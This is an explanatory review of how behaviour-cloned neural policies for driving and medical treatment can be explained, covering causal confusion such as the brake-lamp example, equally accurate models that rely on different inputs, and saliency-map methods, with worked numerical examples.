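# Explaining behaviour-cloned neural policies in medicine and driving: saliency, relational reasoning and symbolic planning compared

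## What is a behaviour-cloned policy, and what would explain it?

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In a self-driving car, the observation may be a set of camera images and the action a turn of the wheel; in a hospital, the observation may be a patient's chart and the action a prescription. Behaviour cloning learns such a rule from examples. Engineers record an expert at work, pair each observation with the action the expert took, and train a model, usually a neural network, to predict the action from the observation. A recorded sequence of these pairs is called a demonstration. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the idea to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. The method is attractive because it turns acting into ordinary supervised learning, the procedure by which a network learns to label photographs, so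 nobody has to write down what good driving or good medicine consists of.

For the same reason, nobody has a written account of the rule the network follows. The network stores that rule in its many numerical weights, and reading them tells a person almost nothing about why the car braked or why the patient got one drug rather than another. Researchers have tried many ways of explaining such policies because their errors can hurt people.

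### The training objective

Write s for an observation, a for an action, and π(a|s) for the probability that the policy gives to a when it observes s. Given N pairs from the expert, behaviour cloning looks for the network weights that minimise

L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ).

Each pair adds a penalty. If the driver braked, the penalty is about 0.1 when the policy gave braking a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gave 0.01. Training adjusts the weights until the average penalty stops falling. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, engineers often minimise the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions, which is equivalent to minimising this penalty if π is a bell curve of fixed width centred on the prediction.

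*Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) describes the clinical version. The clone minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between its choices and the clinicians'. This is equivalent to the objective above, and it does not include the patient's benefit. A clone recommends a statin for high cholesterol because clinicians usually do, and it will also copy clinicians' choices for diseases they do not know how to treat.

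Reinforcement learning, by contrast, starts from a reward, a number that scores outcomes, and searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, traditionally by trial and error. Behaviour cloning learns only from a record of the expert's behaviour, without rewards or trials. So the driver may have braked because they expected a collision, but the training objective does not require the clone to expect anything.

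A low penalty also doesn't guarantee that a policy will drive well. It measures agreement with the expert on recorded data, which is an open-loop test. Driving on the road is closed-loop, because the policy's own actions affect what it sees next. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows a cloned driving model that holds a straight course behind a slowing car and runs into it. The paper attributes this failure to the training data, which contained too few examples of the rare moments before a stop.

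### What people clone

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained driving policies at the chip company NVIDIA on up to 8,192 hours of recordings from more than ten countries. Their network takes in images from three cameras, the car's current motion and a navigation command, such as an upcoming turn. It outputs fifteen points marking the car's path over the next three seconds, and in simulation a rule-based controller converts this path into control commands. The team left out the car's past positions because past motion predicts future motion so well that the network might otherwise have made little use of the cameras. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), from the company comma.ai, describes a policy that imitates drivers and runs in a driver-assistance system on real roads. Its training went beyond plain cloning because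 it took place in a simulator where the policy experienced the results of its own actions.

In hospitals, the demonstrations come from records kept for other purposes. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 78 children in Dallas to clone the decisions of clinicians who manage ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of a failing heart or lungs. Every hour, the model receives 48 values about the patient and the machine and predicts whether each of four quantities will go up, go down or stay the same. The records do not include the clinicians' adjustments, so the team inferred them. For example, they counted a rise of more than 25 mmHg in arterial oxygen pressure within an hour as a decision to raise it. This is a concern for anyone explaining the policy, because blood oxygen can also change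 with the patient's condition, and the model may have learned some physiology as well as the clinicians' habits.

In surgical robotics, behaviour-cloned policies copy movements. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) fixed sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and trained a policy on 849 demonstrations of appendix removal in four live rabbits. The policy then controlled two robot arms and completed the operation in three of four further rabbits, while the surgeon selected the phase of the operation. Here too they withheld an input, the current opening of the instrument's jaws. They report that a policy given this input learns to keep closing the jaws because they are already closed.

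Behaviour cloning can also support reinforcement learning. Training and judging a reinforcement-learning policy on old data requires knowing how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) estimates these probabilities by looking up similar moments in other patients' records. This method uses no neural network, which shows that a cloned policy need not be opaque.

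### The brake lamp and the antibiotic

De Haan and colleagues devised an example in which a car's camera captures both the road and the dashboard. When a pedestrian steps out, the human driver brakes and a brake lamp on the dashboard comes on at once, so braking coincides with both the pedestrian and the lamp in the recordings. A clone trained on the whole image learns to brake only when the lamp is lit. A second clone, trained on the same images with the dashboard masked, learns to brake for the pedestrian. Both reach a low training loss, but only the second drives well. The first clone's mistake is called causal misidentification, which means relying on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it.

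The medical counterpart concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for which doctors often have to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the germ. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Imitation Learning with Dynamic Causal Relations*, took 6,620 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care records, and trained policies to choose among 14 drugs on the basis of eight recorded symptoms. An ordinary behaviour-cloned network matched the doctors' choices with 97 per cent accuracy. (Most of the 14 drugs are presumably absent from most prescriptions, so the figure is easier to reach than it sounds.)

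Suppose such a policy picks vancomycin, a drug that the doctors who advised Zhao and colleagues associate with severe sepsis. The patient has severe liver disease and clouded consciousness, and received a milder antibiotic the day before. The choice may have depended on any of these. Like the brake lamp, yesterday's antibiotic is a trace of the expert's own earlier action, and a policy can rely heavily on such traces. When Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, fitted a decision tree to prescriptions for rheumatoid arthritis, the previous treatment dominated one whole side of the tree. Drivers don't brake because the lamp is on, but doctors do consider what they have already tried, and may hold back stronger drugs because of antibiotic resistance. Whether reliance on the earlier drug is a fault therefore depends on how the policy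 uses it.

### What an explanation could be

People who ask why a policy acted as it did may want different things. A passenger or crash investigator wants to know what in a particular scene led the car to brake. An engineer deciding whether to release the software, or a hospital considering buying the prescriber, cares more about the policy's general behaviour, such as whether it ever relies on lamps or how it treats liver patients. The doctor about to sign a prescription may care most about what would have changed it, for example whether the policy would still have picked vancomycin if the liver tests had been normal. Answering that takes an intervention, a deliberate change to one thing, such as masking the lamp or editing the liver result, to see whether the action changes.

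It also matters whether the explanation is about the human or the clone. In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) fitted a readable model to decisions made in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. They ask which actions the human decision-makers are likely to take in a given situation, and why. When a policy will itself drive or prescribe, the question is why the clone acts as it does, and the answer can differ. For example, the clone may brake because of the lamp when the driver braked for the pedestrian. Hüyük and colleagues also argue against explaining behaviour by inferring the reward that someone seems to pursue, because a reward describes the aim of the whole task and is uninformative about individual actions.

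An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the policy's output depends on, and plausible if people find it convincing. For the lamp-following clone, a picture that highlights the pedestrian would satisfy almost everybody, but it would be false. The correct picture would highlight the lamp, which would look like a software bug. People tend to approve of explanations that match their own reasons, so approval from drivers or doctors is weak evidence of faithfulness.

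A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation covers the whole policy. Correct local explanations of a hundred braking events may not reveal how a driving policy responds to cyclists at night. A correct global summary of a prescribing policy, such as "vancomycin, mostly for severe cases", may still misdescribe its decision for a particular patient.

Researchers compute a post hoc explanation after training, for a network that was not designed to be interpretable. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues did something similar when they fitted decision trees, three levels deep, to predict where their models departed from the clinicians. One region of disagreement about oxygen concentration covered hours when the concentration was above 36 per cent and had changed little. Such a tree is separate from the model and can describe it inaccurately. Matsson and colleagues instead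 use decision trees as the policy itself, so anyone who follows the branches follows the actual computation. This makes the explanation faithful by design but not necessarily plausible, and a tree can grow too large to read. Hüyük and colleagues remark that cloning is arguably transparent when it maps the current observation to an action in some simple way, but becomes a black box when a recurrent network has to process the patient's whole history.

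### The charge against earlier methods

Zhao and colleagues begin their paper by criticising existing ways of explaining neural policies. Some methods give explanations that are "noisy and difficult to interpret". Some are local, working "only in the instance level without a global view of the overall policy". Others make "too strong assumptions on the neural agent and lack generality". They instead propose a policy that outputs, along with each action, a graph of the variables behind it.

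Zhao and colleagues cite two papers for the criticism about noise. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) computes saliency maps, which score each pixel by its influence on the network's output, for agents that play three Atari games. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) presents an agent for 57 Atari games that takes in the screen through an attention mechanism, a set of weights over regions of the image that researchers can display. For the criticism about strong assumptions, they cite *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), whose agent follows plans derived from symbolic rules in a taxi gridworld and in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. They cite no paper for the instance-level criticism, but by elimination it seems to refer to *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Zambaldi, Raposo and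 colleagues (2018), whom they name in the preceding sentence. That agent computes relations among the objects in a puzzle of keys and boxes and in mini-games from *StarCraft II*.

The paper makes this claim in its introduction and never tests it. Its experiments compare the new method with other techniques for discovering causal graphs and with other imitation learners, but not with any of the four methods it criticises. The labels also don't fit very neatly. Saliency maps are a small part of the work by Zahavy and colleagues, which mostly groups game states into clusters and describes how the agent moves among them, and that is a global account. The criticism of Lyu and colleagues is better supported, since they say that they assume rules written by human experts and a pre-trained function that recognises objects on the screen. Mott and colleagues concede that their maps "do not necessarily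 tell the whole story".

All four papers also studied agents that had learned to play games by reinforcement learning, not cloned policies. The saliency maps of Zahavy and colleagues show which pixels most affect the network's value prediction, its estimate of the reward to come. A cloned policy makes no such estimate, so a researcher would have to map the probability of the action instead. In a game, researchers can also alter the screen and watch the agent play on. With a cloned prescriber, they can alter the patient's record and see the new recommendation, but the data don't show how that patient would have responded to it.

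## Why is it hard to say what a cloned policy is acting on?

A cloned policy is hard to explain even though engineers can read every weight, replay any decision and change any input to see what happens. One reason is that the weights are not arranged around things like pedestrians or liver failure. Another is that a set of demonstrations usually fits several rules that would lead to different actions in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

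### Entangled features

A camera image enters a driving policy as a long list of pixel values. Each layer of the network turns the previous list into a new one, and the last layer outputs the action. The policy is hard to explain because each number in the middle layers usually responds to a mixture of things, such as a pedestrian ahead and a lit lamp, and each of those things affects many numbers. Researchers call such a representation entangled.

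De Haan and colleagues tested how entangled inputs affect their procedure, described below, for switching a policy's inputs on and off to find out which ones the expert acted on. They used MountainCar, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The policy received three numbers: the car's position, its speed and the previous action. In a second version, they applied a fixed random rotation, so that each new number was a blend of the old ones. The rotation destroys no information, because it can be undone. Even so, the score of the policy that the procedure found fell from −137 to −145 after 30 trial runs, and from −140 to −165 when the procedure relied on 20 questions to an expert.

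Image networks blend far more than three numbers. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot policy whose image encoder outputs 153,600 values. They argue mathematically that a policy can learn the expert's rule from such values without disentangling them first. This is more useful for training the robot than for explaining what it does, because a list of the values that matter would not show whether they describe the object in front of the gripper or the table under it.

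### No reward to cite

People often explain an action by its purpose, as when a driver says they braked to avoid a collision. A reinforcement-learning agent may brake partly because its estimate of future reward is higher for braking than for steering. Researchers have no such estimate for a cloned policy. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, assume that a reward exists but that the learner never observes it.

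When a cloned prescriber gives vancomycin a probability of 0.9, the number is a prediction of what doctors would do. Saying "the policy chose vancomycin to prevent organ failure" credits the network with an aim that its training never required. An analyst can try to infer a reward from the policy's behaviour, but many rewards fit. For example, a policy that always brakes behind slowing cars is consistent with a reward for avoiding collisions, keeping a legal distance or matching the speed of traffic.

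### What the expert knew, and which expert

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a driving example to separate two problems. The brake lamp is a nuisance variable, which appears in the recordings although the expert ignored it. If the driver brakes because someone honks and the cameras do not record the sound, the horn is an unobserved confounder, which influenced the expert but is missing from the recordings.

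Medical records have many gaps of the second sort. Suppose a doctor orders a blood test and a stronger antibiotic because a patient's skin looks grey, but nobody records its colour. A clone may then learn to prescribe the stronger antibiotic whenever someone has ordered the test. A faithful explanation of the clone would cite the test and could not include the doctor's reason, because skin colour is not among the clone's inputs.

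Shao and colleagues write the expert's recorded action as

a = π_E(s, u) + ε,

where s is what the recordings contain, u is what only the expert could see, and ε is a disturbance that neither the expert nor the learner could see. Their example is airline pricing. Experts set profit margins knowing about seasonal patterns and outside events that the data omit, while changing operating costs push the actual prices up and down. The best a learner can do about u is to average over what it might have been, given the history so far. Ordinary cloning can miss even that average. If the disturbance also affected earlier states, the history carries information about ε, and the clone reproduces part of the disturbance as though the expert had intended it. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work in causal inference for the result that, without further assumptions, nobody can in general recover the expert's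 policy from such data. Their own method works by assuming that the disturbance simply adds to the action, and that disturbances more than a known number of steps apart are unrelated.

Experts also differ. *CausalDrive* (2026) treats a recorded drive as a mixture of the driver's intentions and personal style, and trains on the two separately, whereas most driving systems learn from the mixture. Training on the mixture can produce actions that no expert would defend. If half the doctors in a hospital start a drug when a blood value passes 2 and the other half wait until it passes 4, a well-trained clone will assign a probability of one half to starting the drug at a value of 3. That probability accurately predicts what the doctors do, but it has no clinical basis.

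### Reasons that change along the way

The reasons for an action change over the course of an illness or a drive. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), people taught a robot arm to pick up a cup and place it under a coffee machine. The right movement depends on the cup until the gripper closes, and then on the machine. A single importance ranking for the whole task would put both somewhere in the middle, which is wrong at every moment. Some methods for finding causes assume that these reasons stay the same. Pfrommer and colleagues, for example, require the expert's actions to depend on the same things at every time step, an assumption that Zhao and colleagues drop.

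Even a correct explanation of every decision may not explain where the car ends up. Suppose a policy steers slightly too far left on a long bend, and the correct explanation at each step is that the steering follows the lane marking. Each small error changes the next image, and after a few seconds the car may be in a position that no expert demonstrated, where training did little to determine the policy's output. An investigator needs to explain the whole sequence, which depends on the road and the car's mechanics as well as on the network.

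### How the lamp comes to replace the pedestrian

Closed-loop driving also exposes causal misidentification. Suppose the camera records ten frames a second, with the dashboard brake lamp in view, and the driver brakes for three seconds. The lamp is still dark in the first braking frame and lit in the other 29. The rule "brake if the lamp is lit" is therefore right on 29 of the 30 braking frames, and training penalises it very little. On the road, however, its error on that first frame means that a clone following the rule never starts braking, because the lamp lights only after the clone brakes.

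*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) attributes the correlation between the lamp and braking to a common cause, the hazard on the road, which makes the expert brake and also turns on the lamp. De Haan and colleagues explain more generally that the previous situation and action influence everything in the current observation, leaving many traces that correlate with what the expert does next. Those correlations hold as long as the expert is driving, including in recordings set aside for testing, but can break once the clone's own actions produce the traces. Finding out whether the expert acts on the lamp would require deliberately switching it on or off and watching whether the braking changes. In the notation of causal inference, this requires p(a | do(x)), the distribution of actions when somebody sets x, but the recordings supply only p(a | x).

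De Haan and colleagues tested the diagnosis by giving policies the expert's previous action as an extra input in MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In this "confounded" version, the action appeared as an extra number in the first two problems and as a small digit on the screen in the games. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the extra number and the game screens had no digit. The networks had the same design and learned from the same demonstrations, and all of them reached almost zero error on held-out recordings. With enough demonstrations, the original policies approached the expert's score. The confounded ones needed many more demonstrations, or failed completely. In Pong, the confounded policy had a lower validation loss but also a lower reward, so choosing between the two policies on recorded data would have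 meant picking the worse player.

The misleading clue in these experiments is deliberate. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two policies to drive in the realistic city of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, one with the car's past positions as input and one without.

| Policy | Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
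|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better but had almost twice as many collisions. The collision counts vary widely and would be weak evidence alone, but the distances and interventions support the same conclusion. A car's past positions are useful to a driver, but they also record what the driver has just been doing, so Naumann and colleagues withheld them from their policies.

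To repair a confounded policy, de Haan and colleagues train one network to imitate the expert under all 2ⁿ possible selections of its n inputs. At each training step they apply a random mask that determines which inputs are blanked out, and they give the network the mask as an additional input. After training they run the policy under different masks, record the scores and fit a linear regression to estimate how much each input helps. In MountainCar and Hopper this identified the correct inputs within tens of episodes. In Pong it discarded the printed digit and kept the ball and the paddles. The procedure succeeds because it uses a score for the outcome of each run, which the demonstrations lack. They also tried asking the expert what to do in selected situations, which helped in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games.

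### The same fault in newer policies

Larger networks and datasets have not removed the problem. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reports that driving systems trained mainly by imitation do well on recorded data but often much worse in closed loop, and attributes this to causal confusion. Its own method completed 48.64 per cent of the tasks in Bench2Drive, a demanding closed-loop benchmark, well ahead of the methods it was compared with. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) traces one shortcut to the usual design of such systems, which feeds the car's speed and motion directly to the path planner. The planner can then extend the current motion and make little use of the scene. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites earlier findings that a policy can achieve competitive driving performance from the car's motion and a navigation command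 alone. Such a policy cannot see pedestrians, so a good score on the same test is poor evidence that a policy with cameras is braking for them.

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions show a similar pattern. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take in images and text and output movements. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) notes that their demonstrations often pair a particular scene with a particular instruction and movement, so a model can do well in training while neglecting one of its inputs. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that when experimenters break this association, the robot carries out the task suggested by the visual cue instead of the one in the instruction. *CofactVLA* (2026) tries to remove the shortcut during training by comparing the model's processing with and without the instruction and suppressing what the image contributes by itself. This raised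 the success rate by 52.3 percentage points in tests with real robots in unfamiliar conditions.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a cloned policy relies on irrelevant objects. In simulation, a two-armed robot learned to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. During training, six other cubes always lay in the same places. The standard policy completed 89 per cent of the transfers with those cubes present and 23 per cent without them, although the task was the same. Chen and colleagues then adapted de Haan and colleagues' masking procedure to this policy. The new version, Causal-ACT, completed 96 per cent with the cubes and 82 per cent without them.

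Two other results make it less clear that Causal-ACT identified which parts of the image matter. When Chen and colleagues replaced the mask selected by their search with a random one, the policy still completed 48 per cent of the transfers, about twice the standard policy's rate, so some of the improvement seems to come from training under random masks. An ordinary policy trained on demonstrations with varied numbers and arrangements of extra cubes completed 91 per cent without any search for causes, though this required new demonstrations. The selected mask also consists of 153,600 on-off switches, so a person could not use it as an explanation.

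Dai and colleagues address this problem by having the teacher attach small printed markers to the objects that matter and name them aloud while demonstrating. During training, the system blanks out the rest of the image and requires part of the network's internal representation to match the markers' positions. Afterwards the robot works without markers. In one simulated task, the robot learned from 120 demonstrations to pick up a block from the left or right of a table. When the block lay in the middle, the new method almost always succeeded, while the alternatives succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. Dai and colleagues also gave ten people five minutes to teach the coffee-machine task with each of two methods. Plain cloning succeeded in about 40 per cent of tests, and cloning with markers and speech succeeded in more than 77 per cent, although the second method had fewer demonstrations.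 Identifying the relevant objects therefore helped more than giving extra demonstrations, though this comparison covered only nine arrangements of the table, with three training runs each.

### Why more of the same data does not help

Dai and colleagues explain this with linear algebra, which the brake lamp example illustrates. Here x₁ is 1 if there is a pedestrian ahead and 0 otherwise, x₂ is 1 if the lamp is lit and 0 otherwise, and a is the strength of braking. If we ignore the single frame in which the lamp lags behind, and assume that pedestrian and lit lamp always coincide in the recordings, three simple rules fit the recordings perfectly.

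| Situation | a = x₁ | a = x₂ | a = (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pedestrian, lamp dark (in the data) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian, lamp lit (in the data) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian, lamp dark (never in the data) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No pedestrian, lamp lit (never in the data) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A rule's gradient shows how much the action changes for a small change in each input, and many saliency maps start from it. Here the gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), which correctly show that the first rule depends only on the pedestrian, the second only on the lamp and the third equally on both. When a pedestrian steps out and the lamp is dark, the first rule brakes fully, the second does not brake and the third brakes at half strength.

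Infinitely many other rules fit the recordings, because a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ works whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. One of them is a = 3x₁ − 2x₂, in which a lit lamp reduces braking. Dai and colleagues give the general version. If W* holds the expert's true weights and X is the table of recorded inputs, then W* + V fits equally well for every V with XV = 0. Even a million more recordings in which pedestrian and lamp coincide would not narrow the choice, but a single recording of a pedestrian with the lamp dark would determine both weights.

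The solution a network reaches can depend on its starting weights. Suppose gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts w₁ and w₂ to reduce the squared error. Because the two inputs are always equal, each adjustment changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8). Engineers normally draw the starting weights at random, so in this example chance determines whether the policy depends mostly on the pedestrian or on the lamp.

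### A hundred cloned taxis

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) looks for this effect in policies that act over many steps. In its simulation, a taxi has to collect and deliver passengers without running out of fuel. The taxi receives ten numbers, including its position, its fuel level, the passenger's location and destination, and the number of finished jobs. The program Storm computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs, and that policy's actions in every possible state served as the demonstrations. Gross and colleagues then cloned this expert 100 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

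New passengers appear at random places, so two clones could perform equally in a few test runs by luck. Gross and colleagues used a verification tool that starts at the first state, looks up the policy's action, follows every possible outcome of that action, and repeats this until it has covered every state the policy can reach. Two policies behave identically if this produces the same states with the same probabilities of moving between them. Of the 100 clones, 82 were identical in this sense, and all 82 completed five jobs with certainty. The other 18 fell into nine groups and did not reliably finish.

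Gross and colleagues computed gradient-based importance scores for each of the 82 policies, averaged them over the data and ranked the ten inputs. The rankings differed between policies. They print 21 of the rankings, chosen because each matches at least one other policy's, and even these contain nine different orders. When models perform equally well on the same data but differ in what they rely on, this is called the Rashomon effect. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term in 2001, after a film in which several people give conflicting accounts of a crime.

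The disagreement is milder than the name suggests. In all 21 printed rankings, a flag for the end of the episode comes first, the fuel level and the taxi's two coordinates take the next three places, and whether the taxi has a passenger comes fifth. The rankings differ in whether fuel comes second or third and in the order of the passenger's coordinates near the bottom. The flag's top rank is odd, because the flag presumably has the same value whenever the taxi still has a decision to make. It can still rank first because a gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed, even if that input never does.

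Gross and colleagues then took five policies that behaved identically but had different rankings, and required them to complete more than five jobs. The numbers are the probabilities of completing all the jobs.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
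| 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Majority vote of the five | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Expert | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At seven jobs, one policy always succeeds and two always fail, although no test on the original task could have told them apart. A plausible reason is that the count of finished jobs reaches values absent from the demonstrations, so training never fixed how the networks respond to them. Gross and colleagues also used the verification tool to check what the taxi could achieve if it were free to take any action that at least one of the five policies would choose, and found a way to finish all ten jobs every time. At least one policy therefore always chose the right action, but a majority vote did not reliably pick it.

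The experiment establishes that policies with identical behaviour can differ in ways that matter later. Gross and colleagues did not test whether a policy's importance ranking predicts when it fails, and leave that question to future work, so the experiment does not establish that the rankings reveal those differences. The untested question is the more important one for someone who wants to use explanations to choose the safest of several equally accurate policies.

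### Equally accurate models of real traffic

The taxi is a toy problem with ten inputs. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) measured the same effect on nuScenes, a collection of real driving videos. They converted 2,131 scenes into graphs that show how the objects relate to one another, for example that a pedestrian is close to the car or moving towards it. They trained models to predict the car's action from twelve options, such as steering left slowly or going straight at normal speed, and to identify the object responsible. One group had 100 tree-based models. The other began with 116 neural networks, of which 32 came within 5 per cent of the best one's performance.

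Spieker and colleagues ranked more than 40 features for each model with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. They measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all models produce the same ranking and 0 if there is no agreement. It averaged 0.32 for the trees and only 0.07 for the neural networks, rising to 0.40 and 0.14 when they counted only correct predictions. Most of the disagreement was over the many minor features. The rankings agreed much better on the few most important ones, so an engineer who reads only the top of a ranking can rely on it more than the overall figures imply.

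The 82 taxis behaved identically, but these models were only similarly accurate, so some of the disagreement may reflect models that would act differently in the same scene. The models also predict actions in recorded scenes rather than drive. Spieker and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity comes from the problem as well as the choice of model. They suggest asking what reasons a good model could have for a prediction, instead of why this model made it. That question is sensible for someone studying traffic but wrong for a crash investigator, who has to explain the network that was in the car.

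The ambiguity can also shrink with more data. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, trained many kinds of standard models on five public datasets, including one on heart disease and one on diabetes, and compared their SHAP explanations as the number of training examples grew. The explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 examples and gradually converged with more. The variation at small sizes should worry anyone cloning decisions from a few dozen patients' records, although a patient may contribute many hours of data. The convergence also fits the lamp example, provided the added examples are varied. In a large medical dataset, some patients will have severe liver disease without clouded consciousness and others the reverse, so training can separate the two. But if every hospital in the dataset follows the same protocol, two variables may always change together, and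 more records will not separate them.

### What a test can still establish

The demonstrations may not determine which reasons a clone acts on, but a trained clone can still have definite reasons, because its weights are fixed after training and so is its response to every possible input. An engineer can mask the lamp to find out whether a particular driving policy brakes when a pedestrian appears and the lamp is dark. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test by removing the six cubes. The fall from 89 to 23 per cent showed that their standard policy depended on the cubes.

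Gross and colleagues write that policies with identical behaviour have "different yet equally valid explanations", and that this raises the question of which to trust. The explanations do not conflict if they belong to different networks. The gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, describe two different rules, and the owner of one policy needs the explanation of that policy. Explanations therefore do not carry over from one network to another. A hospital that retrains its prescribing model every year may get the same accuracy each time from a model that depends on different inputs, and would have to repeat its tests after each retraining.

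Tests that separate the effects of two variables that always coincided in training have to use combinations absent from the training data, such as a patient in septic shock with normal blood pressure. The output shows how the network really responds to such a combination. But some of these combinations will occur on the road or in the ward and others can't, and only someone who knows the traffic or the medicine can say which.

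## How does a saliency map explain an action?

Masking the brake lamp tests one suspicion that an engineer already has, while a saliency map scores every input, such as each pixel in a camera image or each entry in a patient's record. For images, researchers usually overlay the scores on the picture as colours, which might show a bright patch on the pedestrian or the lamp. They compute the scores either from the gradient of the network's output with respect to the current input, or by changing part of the input and running the network again.

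### Measuring the slope

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the slope method to networks that classify photographs. The researcher first chooses one number S that the network outputs, such as its score for braking. The saliency of input xᵢ is then the size of the derivative,

Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|,

which is how fast S changes when xᵢ changes slightly and everything else stays the same. Software finds it by backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to work out how each weight affects the error. Here the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues down to the pixels. One backward pass yields the derivatives for the whole image.

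The idea comes from linear rules such as a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where each weight is exactly how much the action a changes per unit change in its input. A network is not linear, but a linear rule approximates it near any given image, with the derivatives as weights. The map is therefore a local explanation, which describes only how the action responds to tiny changes to that image.

A policy that chooses among several actions usually computes an unbounded score for each, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Simonyan and colleagues use the logit because a probability can also rise when the logits of the alternatives fall.

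### Blurring a patch

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, object that the small changes a gradient describes may have no physical meaning, because following them tends to produce images that no camera or game would. They prefer to remove information from one region and see what happens. Covering the region with a grey square would add edges and a colour of its own, so they blur it:

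Φ(Iₜ, i, j) = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(Iₜ) ⊙ M(i, j).

Here Iₜ is the frame at time t and A(Iₜ) is a blurred copy of it. The mask M(i, j) is highest at pixel (i, j) and fades towards zero around it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is the original frame with one soft-edged smudge. The saliency of that spot is

S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I₁:ₜ) − π_u(I′₁:ₜ)‖²,

where π_u is the list of logits, I₁:ₜ is the sequence of frames so far, and I′₁:ₜ is the same sequence with the smudge in its last frame. Greydanus and colleagues put a smudge at every fifth pixel of an 80-by-80 screen, which comes to about 256 runs of the network for one map.

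### The brake lamp in numbers

Suppose a clone brakes with probability σ(6L + P − 3), where L is 1 if the lamp is lit and 0 otherwise, P is 1 if a pedestrian is ahead and 0 otherwise, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the lamp is lit and a pedestrian is ahead, the logit is 4 and the probability of braking is 0.982.

| Measure | Lamp | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
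| Gradient of the braking probability | 0.106 | 0.018 |
| Fall in probability when the input is removed | 0.863 | 0.029 |
| Half the squared change in the logit | 18 | 0.5 |

All three measures rank the lamp first, but its score is about 6, 29 or 36 times the pedestrian's, depending on the measure, so the pedestrian would look much fainter on one map than on another. The gradient also poorly predicts the effect of removing an input. A straight line with its slope of 0.106 predicts that switching off the lamp lowers the probability to 0.876, but the probability falls to 0.119.

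Another clone might brake when either the lamp or the pedestrian is present, with probability σ(8 max(L, P) − 4). With both present, the probability is again 0.982. Removing only one leaves it unchanged because the other is still there, so a map that blurs one thing at a time would be blank, although removing both drops the probability to 0.018. The gradient is undefined when both are present, since raising either input raises the logit but lowering only one doesn't change it. Roads have many such redundant cues; a junction, for example, often has two traffic lights showing the same signal.

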